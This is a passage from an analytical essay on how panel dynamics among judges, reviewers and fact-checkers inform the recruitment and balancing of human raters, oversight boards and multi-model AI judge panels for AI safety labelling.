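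This explains why an outnumbered judge gives in. Epstein and colleagues explain why a majority might give in by adding strength of feeling. Suppose one judge cares a great deal about a case and the other two mildly prefer the opposite result. The first judge's threat to dissent is believable because that judge would gladly do the work. One of the others may decide that the case isn't worth the trouble, perhaps hoping for the same courtesy later. The last judge is then outnumbered and has the same reason to give in. This explanation works only if dissent is burdensome, and the hope of a returned favor also depends on the judges dealing with each other repeatedly.

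Cross and Tiller had earlier raised a problem with this kind of trade. If one Republican appointee cares about the case and the other does not, the one who does not care would seem to gain more by doing a favor for the other Republican. Epstein and colleagues' account therefore works best when both members of the majority care little about the case, which is less likely in the most contested cases.

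Recent evidence also counts against the simplest form of the theory, in which a believable threat to dissent is enough to move a majority. *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President* (Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler, 2026) examined more than 32,000 published decisions from 2017 to 2025. When outnumbered by Democratic appointees, Republican appointees chosen by presidents before Trump dissented about 3.4% of the time, and Trump's appointees dissented about 4.5 percentage points more often. If the theory were right, panels with a lone Trump appointee should have reached more conservative results, but any difference was too small to distinguish from chance. However, the study could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more on these panels, and a defender of the theory could reply that a published dissent is a threat that failed to move the majority.

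Judges can also bargain over the opinion. The judge writing it needs at least one other signature and would usually like both, so an outnumbered judge can offer to sign in return for a narrower rule or a smaller remedy. McCloud cites Sheldon Goldman's interviews with 27 appeals judges in the 1960s, about half of whom described a spirit of "give-and-take" aimed at avoiding public dissent. Such bargaining requires a joint written text and a reason to want everyone's support. It would mostly change the opinion's reasoning, which studies of who won do not measure.

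Some bargaining would show up in the vote counts. Sunstein and his coauthors counted any relief for the plaintiff as liberal, so a Republican majority that offered partial relief to satisfy a Democratic colleague would appear to have switched sides, while a Democratic majority that reduced the relief would not. Bargaining over the amount of relief therefore cannot explain the larger shift in Kim's cases, which was among Democratic majorities, from 79% to 52%.

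### Persuasion, or the pull of a vote

Edwards thinks judges shift because they listen to their colleagues and change their minds. A judge with a different background may spot a weak inference or bring up a precedent the others missed. Persuasion requires discussion, or at least an exchange of reasons, and it can move a majority as easily as a minority. Epstein and colleagues doubt that persuasion explains much of the ideological effect, because people who disagree ideologically rarely argue from shared premises. That objection is weaker when the dispute is about how a written rule applies to particular facts.

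Fischman (2015), in *Interpreting Circuit Court Voting Patterns*, argues that researchers should measure colleagues' influence on a judge by their votes rather than their characteristics. In his view, judges respond to how their colleagues vote, and a colleague's party, gender or race matters because it helps predict that vote. He reanalyzed eleven earlier studies and added three new data sets. In almost every type of case, each colleague's vote for a result made a judge roughly 40 percentage points more likely to vote the same way. McCloud notes that Fischman found this influence even in death penalty cases, where Sunstein and his coauthors had found no colleague effect.

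A simple linear model shows how a vote effect that large can fit with the much smaller effects of party. Suppose replacing one judge changes the vote in that seat by *s* points on average, and each of the other two judges shifts by *c* points. Each of those two responds to both the new judge and the other colleague, so *c* = 0.4(*s* + *c*), which gives *c* = 0.67*s*. If *s* is 13, each colleague should shift by about 9 points, which is somewhat more than the 7 that Sunstein and his coauthors found, but reasonably close for such a simple calculation.

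Fischman considers the pattern consistent with a strong norm of consensus, and says it raises questions about both the strategic and the deliberative explanations. The pattern does not rule out persuasion, because a judge convinced by a colleague will also vote the same way as that colleague. It also gives anyone choosing panel members good reason to consider how candidates vote as well as their political labels, since a conservative who votes like the progressives on the items under review will influence colleagues much as another progressive would.

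Supreme Court justices vote in conference and can switch before the decision comes out, which gives researchers a rare chance to compare votes before and after discussion. In a study of the 1969 to 1985 terms by Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck, cited by Epstein and colleagues, at least one justice switched in 36.6% of cases, usually to join the majority. Justice Byron White moved to the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he began in the minority, and moved the other way only 3.3% of the time. This imbalance looks a good deal like conformity, though persuasion alone might produce some of it, since the majority has more people arguing for its side.

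*Deferring, Deliberating, or Dodging Review* (2020) uses search and seizure cases from 1953 to 2010 to directly compare three explanations: acquiescence, deliberation and strategy. It reports some evidence for all three, with strategy having the strongest and most consistent effects. This is in tension with Fischman's doubts, though the two kinds of analysis may not measure quite the same thing. Several causes probably operate at once. If strategy accounts for much of the effect among judges, a panel without a reviewing body or continuing relationships should show a smaller effect than the courts do.

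### What to expect in four settings

The table applies each explanation to four settings. One of them, the citizens' panel, is a group that meets for one project, hears evidence and writes joint recommendations. All the forecasts in the table are inferences from the court research and from how each setting works.

| Explanation and what it needs | Solitary raters (inference) | Raters who see others' labels (inference) | One-off citizens' panel (inference) | Standing oversight board (inference) |
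|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing: a reviewing body | No effect; raters do not know what others decided | No effect, unless raters can flag a verdict for review | Weak; members could complain to the sponsor | Weak if the board has the last word; stronger if another body can overturn it |
| Information: time to investigate and a way to share findings | No effect on other raters | No effect from labels alone; some if raters attach evidence | Moderate if members can question experts | Potentially strong, especially if members have staff |
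| Dissent cost: costly disagreement, and repeated dealings for returned favors | No effect from colleagues | Some pull on the minority if disagreement threatens a rater's pay | Weak; members soon part | Moderate to strong; weaker if cases are few |
| Bargaining: a joint written text | No effect | No effect | Moderate, mainly on wording | Strong on reasons and remedies, less certain on who wins |
| Persuasion: discussion or exchanged reasons | No effect | No effect from labels alone | Moderate, with some risk of polarization | Moderate; strongest on how to apply a shared rule |
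| Pull of votes: visible votes and a reason to agree | No effect | Moderate, mostly toward the majority | Moderate if members vote openly | Strong if the board values unanimity |

The forecasts for solitary raters are the safest, because none of the conditions is present and only the headcount effect remains.

Showing raters one another's labels puts pressure on them to agree without giving them the reasons behind the labels. A rater who is outvoted two to one can't tell whether the other two noticed something or misread the item. Agreement will probably rise, which could look like better data even if accuracy has not improved. Fischman's figure of 40 points is a poor guide to the size of this effect because it comes from judges who discuss the case and have reasons to agree. If the developer wants the benefit that Spitzer and Talley describe, a field where raters can post a source or point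 out a missed fact would help more than a tally.

Members of a citizens' panel have less reason to protect a working relationship, so a lone member's influence should depend more on having something useful to tell the others. Access to evidence is therefore important, because a member who suspects the panel has missed something can do little about it if the organizers have fixed the reading list in advance.

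A standing board is the group most like an appeals panel, but its differences should strengthen some of the reasons judges shift and weaken others. Its members may work together on every case, so friction should be harder on them than on judges in a large circuit. Where a board's decisions bind the company, as those of Meta's Oversight Board do, an outnumbered member has no higher court to alert. A published dissent can still embarrass the majority, but not if proceedings are confidential, as they are on OpenAI's safety committee.

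Caseload may matter as much as familiarity. Supreme Court justices hear every case together, yet Epstein and colleagues found dissents in 62% of their cases, compared with 2.6% in the courts of appeals. They attribute much of the difference to workload, since a justice writes 8 to 10 majority opinions a year and an appeals judge writes about 54. A board that handles a few cases at length may therefore disagree in public more often than an appeals panel, while a board with a long queue has more reason to settle for agreement.

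## Choosing which differences among raters to balance

When raters work alone, recruiting different people is the most direct way to change a pool's decisions, but people differ in too many ways to balance a pool on all of them. A developer has to decide whose views should count, which depends on what the ratings are for, and then find out which traits predict how people rate the material.

### Matching the pool to the raters' role

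Coyne considers worries about diversity misplaced if raters are there to extend the developer's own judgment. On this view, the developer should pick people who judge as its staff would, and may drop those who don't. OpenAI did something like this for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model it described in 2022. It said it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, and it generally rejected applicants who agreed with those researchers less than 75% of the time.

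When raters supply evidence, the right pool depends on the kind of evidence. To check whether a medication dose is correct, a developer needs people who know about medication. To learn what a community finds offensive, the simplest method is to take a proportional sample of that community. When raters judge whom an output might hurt, Coyne says it is more important for the pool to be diverse (to include a wide range of people) than representative (to match the population's proportions). People in some social positions notice harms that outsiders miss. The difference matters most for small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population would get one place in a representative pool of 100, and a panel of three drawn at random from that pool would include that person only 3% of the time.

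Raters who have authority of their own should be a random, representative sample of the public, since representing the public is their only claim to that authority. The developer also has to agree to accept their verdicts. The table applies these rules mostly to Coyne's examples.

| Question for the raters | Role | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension | People who judge as the developer would |
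| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge |
| Whom might this image hurt? | Evidence about a fact | A diverse pool, with small groups over-represented |
| Is it offensive to repeat these song lyrics? | Evidence about a community | A representative sample of the community |
| Should the model say who won a disputed election? | Authority | A random, representative sample of the public |

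Problems arise when a developer mixes roles without noticing. For example, if it wants to learn community standards but screens out applicants who disagree with its staff, it will mostly learn what its staff think. It may then tell the public that ordinary people set the standard, which shifts responsibility away from the company for decisions it in effect made. Coyne proposes splitting broad qualities such as harmlessness into narrower questions and recruiting separately for each. This costs more, but the developer pays for balance only where the role calls for it.

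### A pool balanced by age, gender and ethnicity

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built one of the most carefully balanced pools so far to judge AI-generated images for their dataset, DIVE. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations of two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups. After they removed careless raters, 637 remained. Each person judged about 50 of 1,000 prompt-image pairs, so about 32 people judged each pair. The pairs included 450 that might show bias, 300 that might be sexually explicit and 250 that might be violent.

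Raters scored each pair from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", once for their own view and once for how they thought others would see it. Overall agreement was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The next table gives the probability that a rater from one group scores harm higher than a rater from another, with 0.5 meaning no difference.

| Comparison | "How harmful do you find this?" | "How harmful would others find this?" |
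|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 higher than ages 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, even the tiny ones for age, because the dataset has almost 32,000 responses. Significance alone is therefore a poor reason to balance on a trait. The effect of raters' identity also depended on how the question was worded. On the five-point scale, the average gap between Black and White raters was 0.43 points when they gave their own view and 0.20 when they estimated other people's. A developer who only wants to know what a community thinks may be able to reduce the effect of an unbalanced pool by asking raters to predict others' reactions, though raters can share a mistaken idea of what others think.

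Combining traits revealed some groups that broad categories hide. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 indicates a shared outlook. The ratio was 1.04 for all raters aged 18 to 27, but 1.38 for Black raters of that age. However, only three of the 41 groups tested stood out clearly after correcting for the number of tests: Black raters overall and the two younger Black age groups. Even young Black raters had an agreement score of only 0.33 among themselves, compared with 0.24 with everyone else, so one or two members can't reliably represent a group.

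Rastogi and colleagues then simulated how the choice of raters would change verdicts. For each pair, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and flagged the pair as unsafe if the average exceeded a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and counted the pairs that one side flagged and the other passed in at least half the draws. South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 bias pairs (5% to 6%) that the rest of the pool passed. White raters passed 17 bias pairs that others flagged. In each category, women flagged 9 to 14 pairs that men passed.

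The rule about half the draws removes some chance differences, because two groups with identical views would split in a given direction at most a quarter of the time. But it doesn't account for chance in which raters saw which image. Each ethnic group contributed only about six ratings per pair, and redrawing five of those six doesn't show how six other members would have rated it. The results for men and women are more reliable, since each gender contributed about 16 ratings per pair.

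The simulation also overstates how much balance would change in ordinary work, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose contentious images. They took them from an earlier collection in which each image's submitter had called it unsafe and five raters trained in safety policy had then judged it. Those six people were divided, with two to four of them calling the image unsafe, on about 17% of the original collection but 53% of the images chosen for DIVE.

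This selection matters even more for the comparison with the trained policy raters. The policy raters missed many images that the balanced pool flagged as biased, and fewer that it flagged as explicit or violent. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that diverse raters are better at catching harms that conventional safety reviews miss. But a majority of the policy raters had called about 53% of the original images unsafe, compared with only 24% of those in DIVE. Choosing images on which the policy raters were split, or had overruled the submitter, raises the share of images they let through. Nobody recorded the policy raters' demographics, so any remaining gap could equally be due to their training or their backgrounds.

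### Politics, and traits that fit the material

DIVE was not balanced on politics, and it admitted only people with at least a technical or community college education. Either trait could affect ratings. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025), published in *The Journal of Politics*, reports that labels for US images and Dutch texts differed significantly by the labelers' gender and political identity across a range of tasks. The article discusses three remedies: adjusting labels for the identity of the labeler, weighting the combined labels to match a target population, and modeling subgroups separately. All three require information about the labelers, which is worth recording even before deciding whether to balance on it.

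*Whose truth is it anyway*, a preregistered Dutch experiment with a close US replication, also found that annotators' ideology and political knowledge could affect how they judged political stances. Ordinary demographic quotas do not cover political knowledge.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) measured the size of such effects for social media posts about US elections, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Annotators' ideology had a V of 0.27 with whether they labeled a post as speculation and 0.17 with whether they labeled it as hate speech. Party affiliation had a V of only 0.07 with the label "conspiracy", and satire showed no notable differences. For a yes-or-no label, V squared is the share of variation that the trait explains, so ideology explained about 7% of the variation in speculation labels and 3% in hate speech labels.

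*PluriHarms* (2026) tested whether 13 rater traits predicted how harmful people rated various prompts. Ten were significant predictors, but together they explained only 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Most of the variation came from the prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain. Raters who had seen more toxic content online gave higher harm ratings, while liberal, male and more educated raters gave lower ones. In the election posts, too, Republicans applied the hate speech label more than other groups, so it would have been wrong in both tasks to expect conservatives to be more permissive.

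Intuition is just as unreliable about other traits. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant difference between men and women in labeling sexist tweets, even though gender seems the obvious trait to balance for that task. Ethnicity made a large difference. Compared with White annotators, Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of calling a tweet sexist, and Latino annotators had about half the odds.

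Adding members of the group that a text targets also does not always make a pool stricter. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of targeted groups with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders gave lower ratings than members to content about Asians, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Members of those three groups may have good reasons for their lower ratings, such as knowing when a phrase is an in-joke. A developer who recruits them only to catch harm that others miss could be surprised when they clear content that outsiders flagged.

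Which trait is useful to balance also depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared five datasets and found that age stood out for toxicity and for doctors' communication with patients, race for politeness, and age and occupation for offensiveness. Demographics were only weakly related to ratings in DICES, a 2023 dataset of chatbot conversations that shaped much of the early work on rater diversity.

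People can disagree widely without showing clear demographic differences. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used ratings of 234 scenarios of possible AI harms, with six or seven members of the public judging each. Agreement averaged 0.07, far below DIVE's 0.24, but no demographic split was significant across multiple types of impact. With so few raters per scenario, the study could have missed modest differences. Even so, low agreement alone does not show that a pool has the wrong demographic mix.

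### Weak predictors can still change verdicts

Most of these studies tested whether groups differ on average. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a person's demographic profile helps predict how that person will rate a text. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with a total of 2,614 raters, and trained a language model to predict individual ratings. One version of the model received only the text, another also received the rater's gender, age, race and education, and a third received the text and an ID number for the rater.

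For raters whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat and the ID number improved them much more. Supplying both was no better than the ID alone. For new raters, adding demographics to the text barely improved the predictions. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the apparent benefit for familiar raters mainly to people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. The model was using a description such as "a woman, 55 to 64, with a college degree" to identify the individual rater. They also cite earlier work in which rater characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in several language datasets.

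This is strong evidence against guessing a person's views from a profile, but weaker evidence against balancing a pool, because a trait that barely helps predict one vote can still affect the verdict. Suppose two groups of equal size flag a borderline item with probability 0.6 and 0.4. Half of all votes are then flags, so the variance of a vote is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's rate is 0.1 from the average, so group membership explains 0.1² = 0.01 of that variance, or 4%. Yet a majority of three raters from the first group will flag the item 65% of the time, compared with 35% for three raters from the second.

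Collecting more ratings averages out individual quirks, but if all the raters come from the first group, 60% of the ratings will still be flags. *Beyond Demographics* also leaves out politics and uses only US raters. Most of its texts were not about any particular group, and Orlikowski and colleagues say effects seem strongest for texts that are.

Some rater characteristics predict judgments better than demographics do, but they are harder to recruit on. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites work in which raters' moral values and past rating behavior predicted safety labels better than broad demographics did, but it still defends demographics as a useful proxy because the alternatives are costly to collect. In *Who and What?* (2026), only two rater characteristics predicted toxicity ratings in all three splits of the data: whether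 the rater was fine with seeing the post and whether they thought it should be removed. Those opinions are so close to the rating that an organizer would have to run the task to learn them.

Another objection to balancing is that it may have little effect on models. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, had four small language models label social media posts and comments for qualities such as hate speech and violence. They took the labels that no human had given, scored how poorly those labels fitted the human ones, and used the scores to build a profile of each model. They then looked for the human raters with the most similar profiles. If models fitted every group equally well, a quarter of each group would fall in the most similar quarter of raters. For men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, the share was usually 21% or 22%, the lowest of ten groups, even though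 they were the largest group in the pool, with 169 people. For women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, it was about 29%.

Lai and colleagues infer that recruiting more raters from a group is not enough to align models with it, and suspect that the bias comes from the text on which models are first trained. Their experiment can't settle this, because they did not train the models on the pool's ratings, so the number of raters from each group could not affect the models. The pattern also depended on the dataset behind the model's profile. When the profile came from the same dataset as the raters, one of the Llama models fitted the young African men second-best of the ten groups. The study is still a warning to developers that they can't tell how well a model serves a group from how many raters they recruited from it. They can find out only by comparing the trained model's judgments with the group's.

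### Disagreements that recruitment won't fix

Some raters disagree because they understood the task differently. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, developed a way to infer each rater's working definition of "unsafe" from their labels alone. They have a language model list concepts that bear on safety, such as false claims, and mark which ones appear in each conversation. For each rater, they then find a short set of rules that reproduces the rater's labels, such as that a conversation is unsafe if it contains a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. Because every rater's rules use the same concepts, the researchers can compare the rules directly.

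As a check, they told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method found the difference. They then returned to DICES, in which 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations. They compared individual raters' rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot dodged a harmful remark without refusing or correcting it, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called such replies safe, but the instructions did not clearly cover them.

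None of these problems requires a different pool of raters. Raters who judge the wrong text need clearer instructions, and the developer has to decide whether evasive answers count as safe. Balancing the pool would not correct the errors of raters who misread the task.

Oesterling and colleagues also found rules specific to demographic groups. For example, millennials objected when a chatbot replied warmly to a flat-Earth believer and then changed the subject, while older raters were more likely to accept it. These rules are better treated as hypotheses than as findings about generations, since the example concerns a single conversation and the researchers warn against using group results to predict what any individual will think.

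Instructions can also shape judgments in less obvious ways. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) read the 5,372 comments that DIVE's raters left. Many raters cited distorted faces, poor image quality or a mismatch between the prompt and the picture among the reasons an image was harmful. If the developer wants raters to judge only safety, it should ask about image quality separately before concluding that they hold different values.

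### Running a pilot before the main recruitment

These results suggest running a pilot on the actual task. The organizer can start with a small batch, read the raters' comments, and clarify whatever they misunderstood. A larger group of raters should then all judge the same items, most of them drawn at random from the expected workload. Adding a set of contentious items helps reveal differences among raters. The organizer should analyze that set separately, or the pilot will exaggerate how often the mix of raters matters.

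Before rating, each person should answer a short questionnaire about basic demographics, politics and anything plausibly linked to the content, such as experience of online abuse. After the rating, the organizer calculates how often each rater flagged items and compares the variation between groups with the variation within them.

Suppose 80 people each judge 100 items, with invented results as follows. Each row splits the same 80 people into two groups of 40.

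| Trait | Average flags in each group | Typical spread within a group | Share of variation between raters explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 35 and 30 | 15 | 3% |
| Experience of online abuse | 40 and 25 | 13 | 24% |

The standard error of the difference between two groups of 40 is about 3 flags in both rows. The 5-flag political gap could easily be chance, but the 15-flag gap by experience of abuse almost certainly isn't. This organizer should therefore balance the pool on experience of abuse and has little reason to pay for political balance.

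Organizers need to repeat the same comparison for each main type of content, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out overall, as the *ModelCitizens* results suggest. Testing many traits also produces false positives. If an organizer tests 13 unrelated traits at the usual 5% threshold and none has a real effect, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. Organizers can guard against this by choosing traits using half of the raters and checking that those traits still predict ratings in the other half.

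Balancing on combinations of traits quickly becomes expensive. Splitting each of DIVE's 30 groups into three political categories would create 90 groups, and keeping each group as large as before would take about 1,900 raters. Most organizers will have to limit themselves to one or two traits, and combine them only if the pilot reveals a combined group with a distinct outlook.

If no questionnaire answer predicts well how applicants will rate, their trial ratings may. The organizer can use these to sort applicants into stricter and more lenient raters and recruit from both groups, much as Fischman suggests judging colleagues' influence by their votes. This method suits a pool that gathers evidence about possible harms, but not one meant to have authority, because choosing people by their ratings undermines the claim that they are a random sample of the public.

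If no difference among raters in the pilot predicts disagreement, a random draw from the relevant population is a sensible default, and the money saved on quotas can pay for more raters per item. The organizer should repeat the pilot when the content or the public debate about it changes.

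## Mixing experts, ordinary raters and AI judges

Panel members also differ in what they know. Spitzer and Talley's model suggests that a colleague who finds new facts can help the whole panel. That seems a good reason to seat an expert on every panel, though experts have political views too, and the other members may not be able to tell which part of an expert's opinion comes from knowledge.

### Specialists on appeals panels

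Appeals judges are supposed to be generalists, but some write far more opinions on certain subjects than they would by chance. Miller and Curry (2017), in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, treated these judges as specialists and asked how they affect a panel. Their data cover 2,595 cases on antitrust, securities, environmental law, and police searches, mostly from 1995 to 2012.

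Specialists voted more ideologically than other judges. A very conservative judge was less likely than a very liberal one to cast a liberal vote, by 8 percentage points among nonspecialists and 19 points among specialists. The evidence was clearest in antitrust and securities cases. The pattern was in the same direction in the other two areas but could have been due to chance.

Miller and Curry (2009), in *Expertise, Experience, and Ideology on Specialized Courts*, had already found that prior expertise strengthened the influence of ideology in patent cases, which are highly technical. This is surprising, since judges who know the law well might be expected to rely less on politics. Years on the bench did not have this effect in patent cases, or in the general appeals courts studied by Curry and Miller (2018) in *Judicial Specialization and Ideological Decision Making in the US Courts of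 Appeals*. One explanation is that specialists care more about their subject and are better at fitting a case to their principles. Another is that judges with strong views on a subject such as the environment seek to write the opinions in those cases. Under either explanation, anyone recruiting people who are already experts can expect them to have strong views.

Other judges tend to follow the specialist. A very liberal nonspecialist cast a liberal vote 45% of the time when sitting with a liberal specialist and 29% of the time when sitting with a conservative one. Some of that difference comes from the colleague's ideology, so Miller and Curry also estimated the effect of replacing one member of a conservative panel with a liberal. With no specialist on the conservative panel, the chance of a liberal vote was 26%. It rose to 33% when the replacement was a liberal nonspecialist and to 37%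 when the replacement was a specialist with the same ideological score. Ideology therefore accounts for about 7 of the 11 percentage points and specialization for about 4. The 4 points are less certain because the margins of error for the 33% and 37% estimates overlap.

Nonspecialists followed the specialist even when they were writing the panel's opinion, so courtesy toward the opinion's writer doesn't fully explain the effect. Miller and Curry think specialists influence colleagues mainly by supplying information. They also acknowledge that busy generalists may defer to save effort, in which case the panel adopts the specialist's conclusion without checking it.

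An obvious safeguard is to seat two experts with opposing politics. The court cases provide no evidence on whether this works, because in all 31 cases where two specialists sat together, they had the same political leaning.

### What experts do with other experts' scores

Grant review allows a more direct test of influence than court records do. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 medical school faculty to score 47 short research proposals from 1 to 8. After scoring alone, most of them saw a range of scores attributed to other reviewers, without names or arguments, and could then revise their score. The researchers had invented the other scores and set them all above or all below the reviewer's own.

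The reviewers revised their scores 47% of the time, nearly always by one point and toward the others' scores. In a small control group, whose members saw only their own scores again, nobody revised. The other scores were invented, so the revisions reflected no new information about the proposals. Even so, the researchers calculated that only two of six winners would have kept their places if the organizers had used the revised scores. Real colleagues' scores would contain some information, and colleagues would rarely all disagree with the reviewer, so 47% is probably too high for an ordinary committee.

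Women revised their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the gap was widest in fields with few women. Reviewers in the top tenth by citations revised about 24 points less often than the rest. To check whether these differences reflected the quality of reviewers' judgment, Teplitskiy and colleagues measured how far each initial score was from the average of the other reviewers' scores. Men and women did about equally well, and highly cited reviewers were no closer to the average than anyone else. This measure is imperfect, since a lone dissenter may be right. Still, highly cited reviewers kept more influence over the result by revising less often, with no sign that their initial judgments were better.

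Reviewers were about as likely to revise their scores when the other scores supposedly came from life scientists in their own area (46.5%) as when they supposedly came from data scientists (47.2%). The proposals called for both kinds of knowledge, so treating the two groups alike may have been reasonable. It would be less reasonable on a panel where only some members know the subject.

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined this experiment with a second one, in which $250,000 of research funding was at stake. Reviewers lowered their scores by an average of 0.73 points after seeing lower scores and raised them by 0.46 after seeing higher ones. Their written comments suggest this was because reviewers who saw lower scores often went back to the proposal to look for flaws they had missed, while those who saw higher scores were more likely to say they trusted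 their first judgment.

The size of this bias is doubtful, though, because a reviewer who has given the top score can only lower it. The researchers could randomly show either higher or lower scores to reviewers who had given middling ones. In the simplest comparison, those reviewers moved down 0.63 points when shown lower scores and up 0.56 points when shown higher ones. If safety reviewers behave the same way, sharing scores would make a panel slightly stricter, which may suit a panel looking for dangerous outputs better than one judging helpfulness.

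Expert judgment also seems better suited to some tasks than others. Boudreau (2026) reviewed 52 published experiments on peer review in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* and concluded that evaluations depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know. He found that peer review screens out unacceptable work more reliably than it ranks good work. By analogy, a doctor should be very useful for catching a dangerous medical answer but less useful for choosing between two sound ones, which is the choice raters often face when they provide preference data.

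### Lay groups against professional fact-checkers

How much expertise a panel needs depends partly on how well ordinary people judge without it. Fact-checking is a good test because professionals and laypeople can judge the same articles. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared the two groups on 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article for up to half an hour, while 1,128 Americans each rated 20 of the articles after reading only the headline and opening sentences.

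The three professionals often disagreed. They all put an article in the same category ("true," "misleading," "false" or "can't tell") only 49% of the time, and each chose a different category 9% of the time. Their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and only 0.56 on political articles. The researchers had discussed early disagreements with them and found reasoned differences rather than carelessness. Treating one expert's verdict as the correct answer therefore builds that expert's idiosyncrasies into the data.

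Small groups of laypeople, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. When the laypeople could see who had published the article, the average rating of eight of them had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66, which Allen and colleagues point out is higher than the 0.62 between fact-checkers.

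That comparison favors the laypeople because it sets them against the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than any one fact-checker's ratings. If the three used the scale in similar ways, a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to about 0.66 × √((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3) = 0.57 with a single fact-checker. By this measure, 22 laypeople agree with a fact-checker slightly less than a second fact-checker would. The result is still impressive for people who read a few lines, and a group of ten costs about $0.90 per article.

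Knowledge had a different effect here than in the courts. Both Democrats and Republicans agreed more with the fact-checkers if they knew more about politics. Many disputes between judges are about what the law should protect, and knowledge can give either side better arguments. The question of whether a headline is accurate usually has an answer, and knowledge helps people find it. Restricting the group to knowledgeable people roughly halved the number of people needed to match the agreement between fact-checkers, but it did not significantly improve groups of 26, in which individual errors already canceled out. Democrats also agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did. Democrats may have been more accurate, or the fact-checkers may have shared their outlook, and we can't tell which from a study that uses fact-checkers as its standard.

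*A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) reports a later, less encouraging test, in which laypeople and fact-checkers judged 135 popular articles from unreliable publishers within 72 hours of publication. A single fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. Randomly chosen and politically balanced lay groups stayed below 63%, and groups of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. Combining the ratings with machine learning raised the best result to 68%, against a professional benchmark of 69.4% on the articles in that comparison.

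Sanderson and Tucker suggest several reasons for the difference. Many of the Facebook articles were months or years old, so the truth was already well known, and some came from mainstream publishers, whose articles laypeople seem to judge better. Laypeople in the later study also read the full article, which may have made misleading stories more persuasive. Lay groups probably do best when the facts are already in circulation. Experts' time is better spent on new claims from sources trying to deceive people and, presumably, on fluent but false answers from chatbots.

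Finer distinctions are also harder. Crowd workers in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) checked politicians' statements with a search engine and agreed little about how true each statement was. When the researchers merged neighboring points on the scale, the workers' judgments separated true statements from false ones well. The subject may matter as well. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites research in which lay ratings of credibility were closer to journalism experts' ratings than to scientists'.

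Lay panels may also depend on experts who are not on them. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users write notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein et al., 2025) found that the notes cite fact-checkers up to five times as often as earlier research had reported, and that successful notes rely on fact-checkers' work. Replacing fact-checkers with Community Notes could therefore remove evidence that its users need to write good notes.

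### Nine AI judges worth two votes

Developers now routinely use language models as judges, often several at once in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models were given four tests of 1,000 items each. Three use everyday reasoning problems, such as whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models choose the better of two AI responses, and there is a fixed answer key.

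Kohli compared the panel's majority vote with that of a simulated panel in which each judge was just as accurate, including on harder items, but made its mistakes independently.

| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (simulated) | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI (the same task, other sentences) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
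| AlphaNLI (which explanation fits better?) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench (which response is better?) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

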